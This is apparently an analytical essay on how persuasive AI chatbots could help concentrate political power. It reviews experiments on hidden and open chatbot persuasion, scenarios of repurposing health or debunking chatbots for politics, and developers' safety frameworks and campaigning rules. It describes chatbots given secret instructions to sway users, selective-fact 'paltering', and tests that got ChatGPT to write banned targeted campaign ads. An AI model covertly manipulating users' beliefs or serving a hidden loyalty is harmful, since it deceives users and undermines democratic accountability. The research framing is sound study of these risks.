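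Such an assistant would also control much of what the official reads. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is mainly about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but the argument also applies to a system that secretly works for a person, or has what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call a secret loyalty. The post suggests that such a system could mislead people with true statements instead of lies, but offers this as an impression with little evidence.

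Suppose a plan needs five officials and an AI has an even chance of persuading each one. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is about 3%, and anyone who refuses might expose the plan. Many governments divide armed force between separate organisations partly for this reason, a practice known as counterbalancing. But if the officials all used the same assistant, they would no longer be deciding independently. An official who took doubts to a colleague might hear the same slanted analysis again.

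Researchers have not tested AI persuasion in anything close to a coup, where an officer who joins risks prison or death. In the fundraising experiment that compared AI with professional canvassers, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat. Four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. We can infer very little from these results about whether AI could persuade an officer to join a coup.

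### Steering a chatbot that people already use

A company or government that controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. It can change what the chatbot tells every user by editing the system prompt or retraining the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed straight away because the claims had nothing to do with their questions, but a subtler change might go unnoticed for longer.

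Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built a chatbot with web search and most other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

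| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized effect on attitudes | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument (words) | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The effect of the hidden persuasion on the hypothetical vote could easily have been zero. The results were weak partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

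The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one because of their group assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. People whose usual conversations offered more openings for the arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their views didn't move any further. A brief remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the issue itself.

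People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it about as much as the others during the study, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to detect and regulate. Their experiment is good evidence that a chatbot has little effect when it occasionally slips in arguments about a single policy, but they deliberately kept its instructions restrained and did not retrain the model to be more persuasive. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. This had a standardized effect of 0.17, which fell to 0.10 after three weeks.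 A provider that could steer users towards a subject might therefore persuade them more effectively than one that waited for it to come up.

A provider could also have its chatbot leave out information, such as news of a protest or a court ruling, and users would have no odd remark to notice. Velez and colleagues tested added arguments, so their results don't show how well omission would work. Outside auditors could look for both added arguments and omissions by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

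### Would persuasion make much difference?

Sceptics argue that the main obstacle is getting people's attention. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A campaign with a persuasive chatbot but few users would achieve little. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

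The same argument makes a dominant provider look more dangerous than a campaign, because even a very weak effect can change more votes if it reaches far more people. In the electorate of 10 million described above, suppose that 5 million people use one chatbot and that hidden persuasion shifts 1% of their votes. The provider would shift 50,000 votes, compared with 20,000 from the campaign's half a million conversations. The true number would probably be lower, because many users would already agree with the provider and the 1% estimate is so uncertain.

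Rival messages should also partly cancel out. If both candidates have equally good chatbots and similar reach, neither gains much. That would change if one side had exclusive access to the best system, one of the main dangers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Even if campaigns had equal access, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that the companies supplying the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Hidden persuasion is another problem because opponents can't answer arguments they don't know about, though the users in the basic income experiment did notice that something was off.

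Effects in experiments usually shrink in ordinary life, and the basic income experiment showed this within a single group of participants. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to significantly change election results soon, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. This seems right for current chatbots that briefly discuss politics with strangers, but it is less reassuring about future systems. The experiments so far have lasted minutes or weeks, while a personal assistant or AI companion could talk with someone for years. Vargiu and Nai also describe a chatbot specially trained to combine every method researchers had found to work, with an estimated effect of 26 points on people who initially disagreed. Nobody has yet tested how persuasive such a system would be over a long relationship.

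Perhaps the best reason to doubt that persuasive AI would matter much is that rulers often don't need people to believe them. A government that can identify and arrest protesters doesn't have to convince them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, which used to require large numbers of informants and officers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers militaries and bureaucracies made up of AI systems that stay loyal to whoever controls them. A leader with both AI surveillance and loyal AI forces would have little need for persuasion.

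But someone has to build and approve those systems first. Legislators have to fund automated forces, officers have to accept them, and the public has to tolerate them or fail to notice. Persuasion could matter a great deal in this period, even if it mattered little afterwards. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists coercion as one way to disempower people and control over what they know and believe as another. A government could use both, for example by using surveillance to find people who were wavering and then focusing a chatbot on them.

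### Turning a health chatbot to politics

A government that already runs a persuasive chatbot for vaccination could reuse it to win political support. *Trapped in a Web* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) describes a precedent that did not involve AI. Before Hungary's 2022 election, the government sent messages echoing the ruling party's campaign to people who had given their contact details when they registered for a COVID-19 vaccine. There is no well-documented case so far of anyone redirecting a health chatbot in this way.

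A health chatbot would help someone seize or keep power most by giving them reach, which political persuaders usually lack. Chaco's vaccination chatbot, for example, could already message nearly 250,000 people and record who responded. A new operator could keep the phone lists and replace the vaccine messages with political ones. Staff who had learned which wording got people to book an appointment could run the same tests to find wording that got them to vote. If the chatbot used a language model, changing its goal might take only a new system prompt.

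Personal data would probably make AI persuasion only slightly more effective. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the earlier experiments on British political issues, personal information also helped only a little. A government could use medical records to find or threaten people, but it could do that without a chatbot.

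It is unclear how much the public's trust in a health chatbot would carry over to politics. In the basic income experiment, hidden persuasion had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance. People who trust a clinic's advice about boosters may not trust its views on the constitution. If people came to see the chatbot as partisan, it would probably also become less persuasive, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found. A health agency that lent its chatbot to a campaign might therefore win the campaign few votes and make its own vaccine advice less credible.

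Other obstacles would remain. People asking for the nearest clinic have not agreed to discuss a third term for the incumbent, and a health chatbot has even fewer natural openings for politics than a general one. Most recipients of Chaco's messages did not continue past the first one. Health workers could refuse to take part or tell journalists. The incumbent would still face rival campaigns and the courts, and would need the security forces to obey.

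A debunking chatbot might need less modification than a vaccine chatbot. A claim that the president is secretly planning to cancel an election sounds like a conspiracy theory even when it is true. The operator could add it to the list of theories to debunk without changing the rest of the prompt. The chatbot would argue, politely and with specific evidence, that people had nothing to worry about.

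## Can the ability to persuade be limited without losing the benefits?

A capability limit would make a model less persuasive for everyone, so nobody would need to judge who was using it or why. How much benefit would be lost depends on where the persuasive ability comes from. If it comes mainly from broad knowledge and clear writing, a limit would also make the model worse at debunking and teaching. Developers would lose very little by leaving out training aimed at persuasion if that training is the main source. In the largest study of this question, models without persuasion training already achieved most of the persuasive effect of models that had it.

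### Where persuasive ability comes from

In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. They varied the model's size and training, the strategy in its prompt, and whether it had personal information about the participant. The table shows how far opinion shifted without each change and how much the change added.

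| Change | Shift without it (points) | Added by the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first row is an average across models that differed in computing power by a factor of more than 10,000. The researchers also gave a group of open-weight models identical conversational training to separate the effect of size from other differences. In that group, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points.

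Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size, by 3.5 points. By the study's estimate, a model would need more than 100 times the computing power to gain that much from size alone.

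The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, and the company may not have meant to make the model more persuasive. A rule against deliberate persuasion training therefore might not have prevented the largest increase in the table.

All of these models are now old, and their successors may be considerably more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice as effective as GPT-4o at promoting a conspiracy theory. Those experiments involved different participants and a different kind of belief from those in the table, so the results can't be used to extend it. But they suggest that estimates based on model size alone are a poor guide to how fast commercial models become more persuasive.

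A rule that kept chatbots from using people's data would protect their privacy, but on these figures it would remove only about 5% of the persuasive effect.

### Why facts did most of the work

Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, the most effective was supplying plenty of facts and evidence, which shifted opinion 27% more than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction, namely moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (beginning by drawing out the listener's views).

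Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. When prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models. The reward model, trained only to predict changes of opinion, also tended to pick replies with more claims.

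This evidence is partly correlational because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims. A prompt that produces more facts may also produce longer or more confident replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also very uncertain (0.77, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies to compare. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the training instead of the prompt, and it fits the experiment in which debunking stopped working once the model could not present counterevidence.

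Capability limits face a serious problem because facts are important to persuasion. A model that explains vaccine safety to a worried parent has to recall relevant facts quickly and put them in plain words, and so does a model that argues for a tax cut or a third presidential term. Capping the number of factual claims in each reply might be the most direct way to make a chatbot less persuasive, but it would also take away what makes debunking work and make the chatbot worse at teaching almost any subject.

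### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

The claims that persuade people are not always true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. About 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

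Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in open-weight models. The newer version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training were estimated to shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

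Asking for facts produced more errors, plausibly because a model asked for 25 facts runs out of those it can state reliably and fills in the rest with guesses. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a large open-weight model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This was a fairly weak test, because the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little. Across all the versions, models that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. These results suggest that the falsehoods were mostly a by-product of making more claims.

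Developers may be able to reduce errors while keeping most of the persuasive effect. Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations unintentionally raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness unchanged. When Costello and colleagues told a debunking chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it also worked about as well as before.

Making models smaller would be a worse solution. Among the open-weight models with identical training, the smaller ones were less persuasive but also less accurate. A health agency that had to use a small model would probably change fewer minds and give more wrong answers. But newer commercial models were not always more accurate. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for the older GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, so an agency would do better to test a model's accuracy than to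 infer it from its size or age.

### What developers could withhold

Training aimed at persuasion is much easier to leave out than general knowledge. The reward model accounted for about a quarter of the total effect in open-weight models (2.3 of 9.6 points), but only about 6% in commercial models. The researchers suggest this is because commercial models give more consistent answers, which leaves the reward model fewer distinct options to choose between.

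If developers withheld persuasion training, current public health projects would lose very little, because the original debunking experiments and the main trials on the HPV vaccine used ordinary commercial models. Propagandists would also lose very little, since the standard version of GPT-4o could already promote conspiracy theories effectively. Withholding the training would mainly limit how persuasive future systems become.

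This could still be worthwhile, because the tested method was probably not the strongest available. The reward model chose between replies that a chatbot had written using a single strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect it would do better if it could choose between strategies as well. They also used it only to select replies, and using its scores to retrain the chatbot might have a larger effect.

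Persuasion training can also partly make up for a model's small size. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, can run on a laptop. With the reward model's help, the shift it produced rose from about 6 points to about 9, as Hackenburg and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper.

However, the small open-weight model wrote the replies, and a large commercial model chose between them. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's retraining service using 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. OpenAI could have refused that training job, at least if it had recognised its purpose. It would also be expensive for someone else to pay tens of thousands of people to have new conversations.

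Neither obstacle is likely to last. A large open-weight model could probably do the choosing, though the study did not test one. The researchers have published their code and replication materials, which would make the work easier to repeat. A company with a popular chatbot could also collect far more conversations than any research team, and would need only some sign of whether users had changed their minds. The most useful commitment from a developer may therefore be never to reward its models for changing users' opinions. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, but repeated tests of the models could reveal a suspicious jump in persuasiveness.

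### Could developers remove the ability afterwards?

Researchers know much less about removing persuasive ability from a model than about adding it. Training a model to refuse does not remove the ability, since GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories after FAR.AI removed its refusals.

Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which train a model to stop producing certain knowledge. They have tried these mainly on fairly self-contained subjects, such as dangerous biology, and even there a modest amount of further training has often restored the knowledge. Persuasion is harder to remove because a model has no comparable set of facts that it uses only to persuade.

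In principle, a developer could use a reward model to send users the reply predicted to change their minds least, rather than most. Judging by the results above, these replies would tend to contain fewer facts, so the chatbot would be less persuasive because it was less informative.

A narrower approach is to train models not to use particular manipulative tactics, such as playing on guilt or inventing a deadline. Models could still explain things honestly, and people would be protected from manipulation even when the chatbot's conclusion was correct. But supplying facts was the most effective strategy Hackenburg and colleagues tried, so a model without those tactics might still be highly persuasive. It could also still mislead people with carefully selected true statements.

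To show that the ability to persuade can be removed without losing the benefits, researchers would have to make a model less persuasive, then check that it could still correct false beliefs and teach a subject as well as before, and that a little retraining did not restore the ability. No such test seems to have been published. Until one is, it would be unwise to rely on building a model that is knowledgeable and articulate but cannot persuade.

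### OpenAI's persuasion category

Developers can measure an ability they can't remove, and take precautions when it reaches a certain level. Several companies do this for dangerous abilities in general. Their published frameworks describe which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously, and graded each from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies, listed only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as risks OpenAI tracked.

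OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for tracking an ability. The ability must have a plausible way of causing severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company must also be able to measure the ability. The harm must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

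Persuasion clearly meets the requirement that the company can measure it. It is less clear that it meets the severity requirement. A chatbot that helped a president stay in office illegally might not kill anyone at first or cause an obvious financial loss, so the definition could miss one of the worst political harms. Persuasion may or may not meet the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible. Costello and colleagues reversed the effect of their conspiracy chatbot within minutes, but a change of government is much harder to reverse.

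The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its rules against political campaigning and manipulation, its investigations of influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them), and its support for laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content.

A good argument for monitoring models for misuse after release is that the damage an influence operation does depends on its accounts and audience as well as on the model, and a company can't see the accounts and audience before release. But monitoring works only if whoever runs it wants to stop the misuse. It would offer little protection if the company's own leaders, or a government with power over them, were using the model to stay in control. It also can't reach people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

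Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks and might now treat it as a broader matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the company would no longer require safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Such training is one of the things that make models more persuasive.

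The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more basic objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI had left persuasion out because it was thinking of "mundane and reversible" harms, and that the harms from future systems would not stay that way. Mowshowitz also put the company's reasoning to o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and got the answer that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", along with a recommendation to bring the category back. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer can depend heavily on how someone asks the question.

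The main objection is fair, but it is a prediction. Today's experiments support OpenAI's view of present models but provide little evidence about much more capable ones. Keeping persuasion on the list would have committed OpenAI to checking for stronger effects before each release, a modest amount of work compared with the rest of its testing.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added a threshold for what it calls harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests for such manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

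Google DeepMind kept the threshold in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company describes the threshold as exploratory and doesn't specify in the published definition how many points of belief change would count as substantial.

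Before a new frontier model's first public release, the company runs tests intended to give early warning that the model is nearing a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company must add safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned assessment of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse, watching for misuse, acting against accounts and verifying users' identities. The company does not have to make the model less persuasive. OpenAI's framework similarly states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". The thresholds therefore determine when use restrictions and access controls become necessary, and are not strictly limits on capability.

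Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold as for one that reaches its biological or cyber thresholds. It argues against stronger protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. That seems reasonable for a campaign that unfolds over months, but it is less convincing for the last days before a close election, when there may be no time to respond.

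Another part of the framework could weaken the threshold in practice. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, the company may consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. If they do, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Persuasive models are already widely available, so this reasoning could justify releasing almost any model that is only slightly more persuasive than its rivals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but one that still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

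Google DeepMind has published much of its testing method. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine studies in the United Kingdom, the United States and India in which Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told the model to manipulate people in simulated investment decisions and choices about dietary supplements, among other subjects. They measured how often it used manipulative tactics and whether it succeeded.

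The model was least effective on health, and its success in one subject did not predict its success in another. This makes a single threshold hard to set. A model could pass a test about investments and still be dangerous in an election, so a company has to test each kind of decision it is worried about. The health result also doesn't mean that people are safe from bad medical advice, because a preference between supplements matters much less than a decision about a vaccine.

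Tests need to measure whether a chatbot persuades people as well as which tactics it uses, because plain facts worked so well in the political experiments. A test that only counted guilt-tripping or false urgency would give a good score to a chatbot that misled people with a long list of selected facts. King says the laboratory wants to study higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, but is still working out how to do so ethically. Researchers can't try to talk people into serious harm, so tests of this kind will always leave some doubt about the worst cases. Repeating the same test on each release could still catch a sudden increase like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

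### What the law brought back

European regulation has given companies another reason to assess manipulation. Developers can follow the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. The template lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must always assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

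The template defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition therefore covers an attempt to win over a few generals or election officials as well as a campaign aimed at voters. For each risk, the developer defines levels of ability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and describes the safeguards each level requires.

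OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It puts harmful manipulation back on the list of risks. It also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than the company's own framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

OpenAI's handling of manipulation has changed less. The document sets out three levels of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company describes its approach as exploratory and again prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, with no mention of targeting individual decision-makers. Without defined levels, no test result would oblige the company to delay a model for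 being too persuasive.

Anthropic also has two policies. The voluntary one, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been at version 3.4 since July. It has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for the automation of research. It has none for persuasion, even though its definition of catastrophe goes beyond deaths and financial damage to include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy leaves other risks to the company's usage rules and its research on the effects of AI on society.

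The second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation. Anthropic says that the framework uses a tiered system to evaluate models for the risks it lists, and that the company uses it to comply with the Californian law and other regulations. Anthropic supported that law, which requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

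OpenAI and Anthropic both assess manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators, but leave it out of the lists of thresholds they chose themselves. The legal duty to publish a framework has at least kept both companies considering the subject, but it has not produced an agreed measure of when a model is too persuasive. A company can also meet much of the duty by describing how it will monitor for misuse once the model is in use.

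## What have developers' rules on political use done?

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, it cited its rules against political campaigning as one of the remaining protections. So far, such rules have worked better against organised operations and openly run campaign chatbots than against ordinary users who ask for a campaign message.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's broad early rule banned "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", including material aimed at particular demographic groups, as quoted in Mozilla Foundation's *A simple experiment by Mozilla generated targeted campaign materials, despite OpenAI's prohibition* (2024). In January 2024, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and that until it knew more, nobody could use them to build campaign applications.

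OpenAI's main policy still bans political campaigning, but its current guidance defines the term more narrowly. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, openly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, analyse polls, brainstorm slogans and draft a speech for a person to deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to mass-produce emails, texts or posts, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks with the public. Messages tailored to individuals or groups of voters break the rule even if a person checks each one. The limits apply to everyone, including people with no connection to a campaign. OpenAI says it aims to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

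Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noted that OpenAI's formal policy against any political campaigning is in tension with its election statement, which rules out only the "scaled" kind. The narrower rule is also hard to enforce. A campaign may ask ChatGPT for a paragraph of a speech, but it breaks the rule if it then pastes that paragraph into 100,000 emails. The pasting happens outside ChatGPT, so a single conversation doesn't show whether the model should refuse, and OpenAI has to look for patterns across many conversations.

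Anthropic started with an even broader ban. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, prohibited using Anthropic's models to promote "a specific candidate, party, issue, or position", or to ask for votes or donations. In September 2025, the company replaced this with a ban on uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters. Users had complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). By April 2026, one of the company's tests counted requests to write campaign content as legitimate ones that Claude should fulfil.

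An honest campaign chatbot open to everyone would therefore break OpenAI's rules but apparently not Anthropic's. OpenAI's rule is probably better aimed at persuasive power, because in the experiments described earlier, conversation added much more to a model's effect than personal information did. Anthropic has dropped its ban on the more persuasive format and kept its ban on targeting. But targeting raises other concerns, because it can invade people's privacy and lets a campaign make incompatible promises to different groups without the groups noticing.

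Other large developers had published less by June 2026, when Bernard compared them. Google's election page cited rules for search, advertising and YouTube, but described no safeguards against using Gemini to make deceptive content. Meta's statement covered labels for AI-made advertising and action against deceptive campaigns on its platforms. It didn't mention safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot or the Llama models, although Llama's terms of use forbid creating or promoting disinformation. xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot would readily endorse candidates. America.gov runs on Google's and xAI's models, so OpenAI's stricter rule does not apply to it.

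### Three chatbots under the rules

The table uses three invented chatbots to show what the rules allow and prohibit. The first, run by a health department, encourages parents to vaccinate their children. The second, run by a campaign group, argues for a ballot measure to add fluoride, which helps prevent tooth decay, to a town's water. The third rebuts claims that the Democrats stole the 2020 US presidential election. No company has ruled on these cases, so the answers in the table are interpretations of the published rules.

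| Rule | Vaccines | Fluoride measure | Stolen-election claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed, unless it serves a campaign |
| Anthropic, June 2024 to September 2025 | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Anthropic, since September 2025 | Allowed, perhaps with extra safeguards | Allowed if honest and untargeted | Allowed if honest and untargeted |
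| Meta's terms for Llama | Allowed if it avoids disinformation | Allowed if it avoids disinformation | Allowed if it avoids disinformation |
| Google and xAI | No clear election rule | No clear election rule | No clear election rule |

The vaccine chatbot is the easiest case, because it doesn't involve a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Anthropic's 2024 policy still required extra safety measures for tools that affect healthcare decisions, and the company's requirements for high-risk consumer tools include human oversight and disclosing that the tool is an AI. Human oversight would be hard for a chatbot that talks with thousands of parents at once. The department could also stray into politics unintentionally. If legislators were considering ending school vaccine requirements and the chatbot suggested that parents write to them, that would probably count as lobbying, which OpenAI forbids.

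OpenAI's rule bans the fluoride chatbot whichever side it takes and however accurate it is, so the company doesn't have to decide who is right about fluoride. But the rule also covers implied advocacy by any user, including the health department. If a department chatbot had explained the benefits of fluoride for years, the same answers might break the rule as soon as the town scheduled a vote.

Anthropic's current rule would let both sides run a chatbot, but someone would have to judge whether each one was deceptive. In 2024, a US government review linked lower IQ in children to drinking water containing more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, over twice the 0.7 milligrams that American health officials had long recommended. A chatbot run by opponents of fluoridation could report this finding accurately but leave out the difference in dose. This would be paltering, and most people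 would probably call it deceptive.

In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, an OpenAI model argued against theories about fraud in the 2020 election. A research team or a non-partisan group could probably run such a chatbot under OpenAI's present rules. A political party could not, because OpenAI bans public campaign chatbots. The rules are less clear when a candidate repeats the fraud claims, because rebutting the claims may imply opposition to that candidate. Under Anthropic's rules, the operator would also need to be careful about how it found an audience, since sending the chatbot to voters likely to believe the claims might count as targeting.

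Both companies forbid chatbots that spread false claims about election fraud. To apply that rule, someone has to know whether the election was fair. That is easy for the 2020 election because many courts and recounts examined it. It would be much harder in the days after a real fraud, when an incumbent could use the same chatbot to dispute true accusations. A company that relied on official results might block the opposition's accurate messages as misinformation.

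### Campaign messages and campaign chatbots

In August 2023, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for messages urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Donald Trump and city dwellers in their 20s to vote for Joe Biden. ChatGPT wrote both, although OpenAI's rules forbade campaign messages aimed at particular groups. A member of OpenAI's policy staff told the Post that the company didn't want its safeguards to accidentally block harmless material, such as campaigns to prevent disease. A request for a message persuading mothers to vote for a candidate looks much like a request for one persuading them to vaccinate their children.

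The Mozilla Foundation ran a similar test on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its plans for that year's elections. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with the foundation, used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to create personalised campaign adverts for several types of voter, in about five minutes and without special tricks. The foundation concluded that OpenAI did not appear to enforce its policies. The test is good evidence that OpenAI had not trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because OpenAI might have acted against an account that produced thousands of adverts but not one that produced a few.

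OpenAI did act a few days later, when the violation was public. A group supporting Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, had paid for Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the candidate but disclosed that it was an AI. OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, the start-up that had built it, citing its rules on political campaigning and impersonation. According to the Post, the group had already asked Delphi to switch from ChatGPT to open-source technology after the newspaper asked about OpenAI's rules. The chatbot briefly ran that way before Delphi took it down.

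This is the clearest known case of OpenAI's rule stopping a persuasive political chatbot. It was also an easy case, since the chatbot had a public website, an identifiable developer and journalists asking questions about it. Someone who used ChatGPT to write adverts and sent them out under another name would have been much harder to find. The attempted switch to open-source technology shows how a campaign less worried about bad publicity could continue after a ban.

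Campaigns were still using OpenAI's products in 2026. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Post analysis of campaign finance records in which 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. According to the Post's headline, campaigns were making adverts with AI even though ChatGPT bans them from doing so.

We can't infer from the figure of 39 how many candidates broke the rules. OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for memos, scheduling and speeches, so a subscription may be legitimate. The records could also miss a good deal of use, for example by consultants who pay for their own subscriptions or staff who use free accounts. To find out whether a campaign had broken the rules, an outsider would need to trace its published messages back to ChatGPT, but plain text usually carries no reliable sign of which model wrote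 it.

### How well does Claude follow Anthropic's rules?

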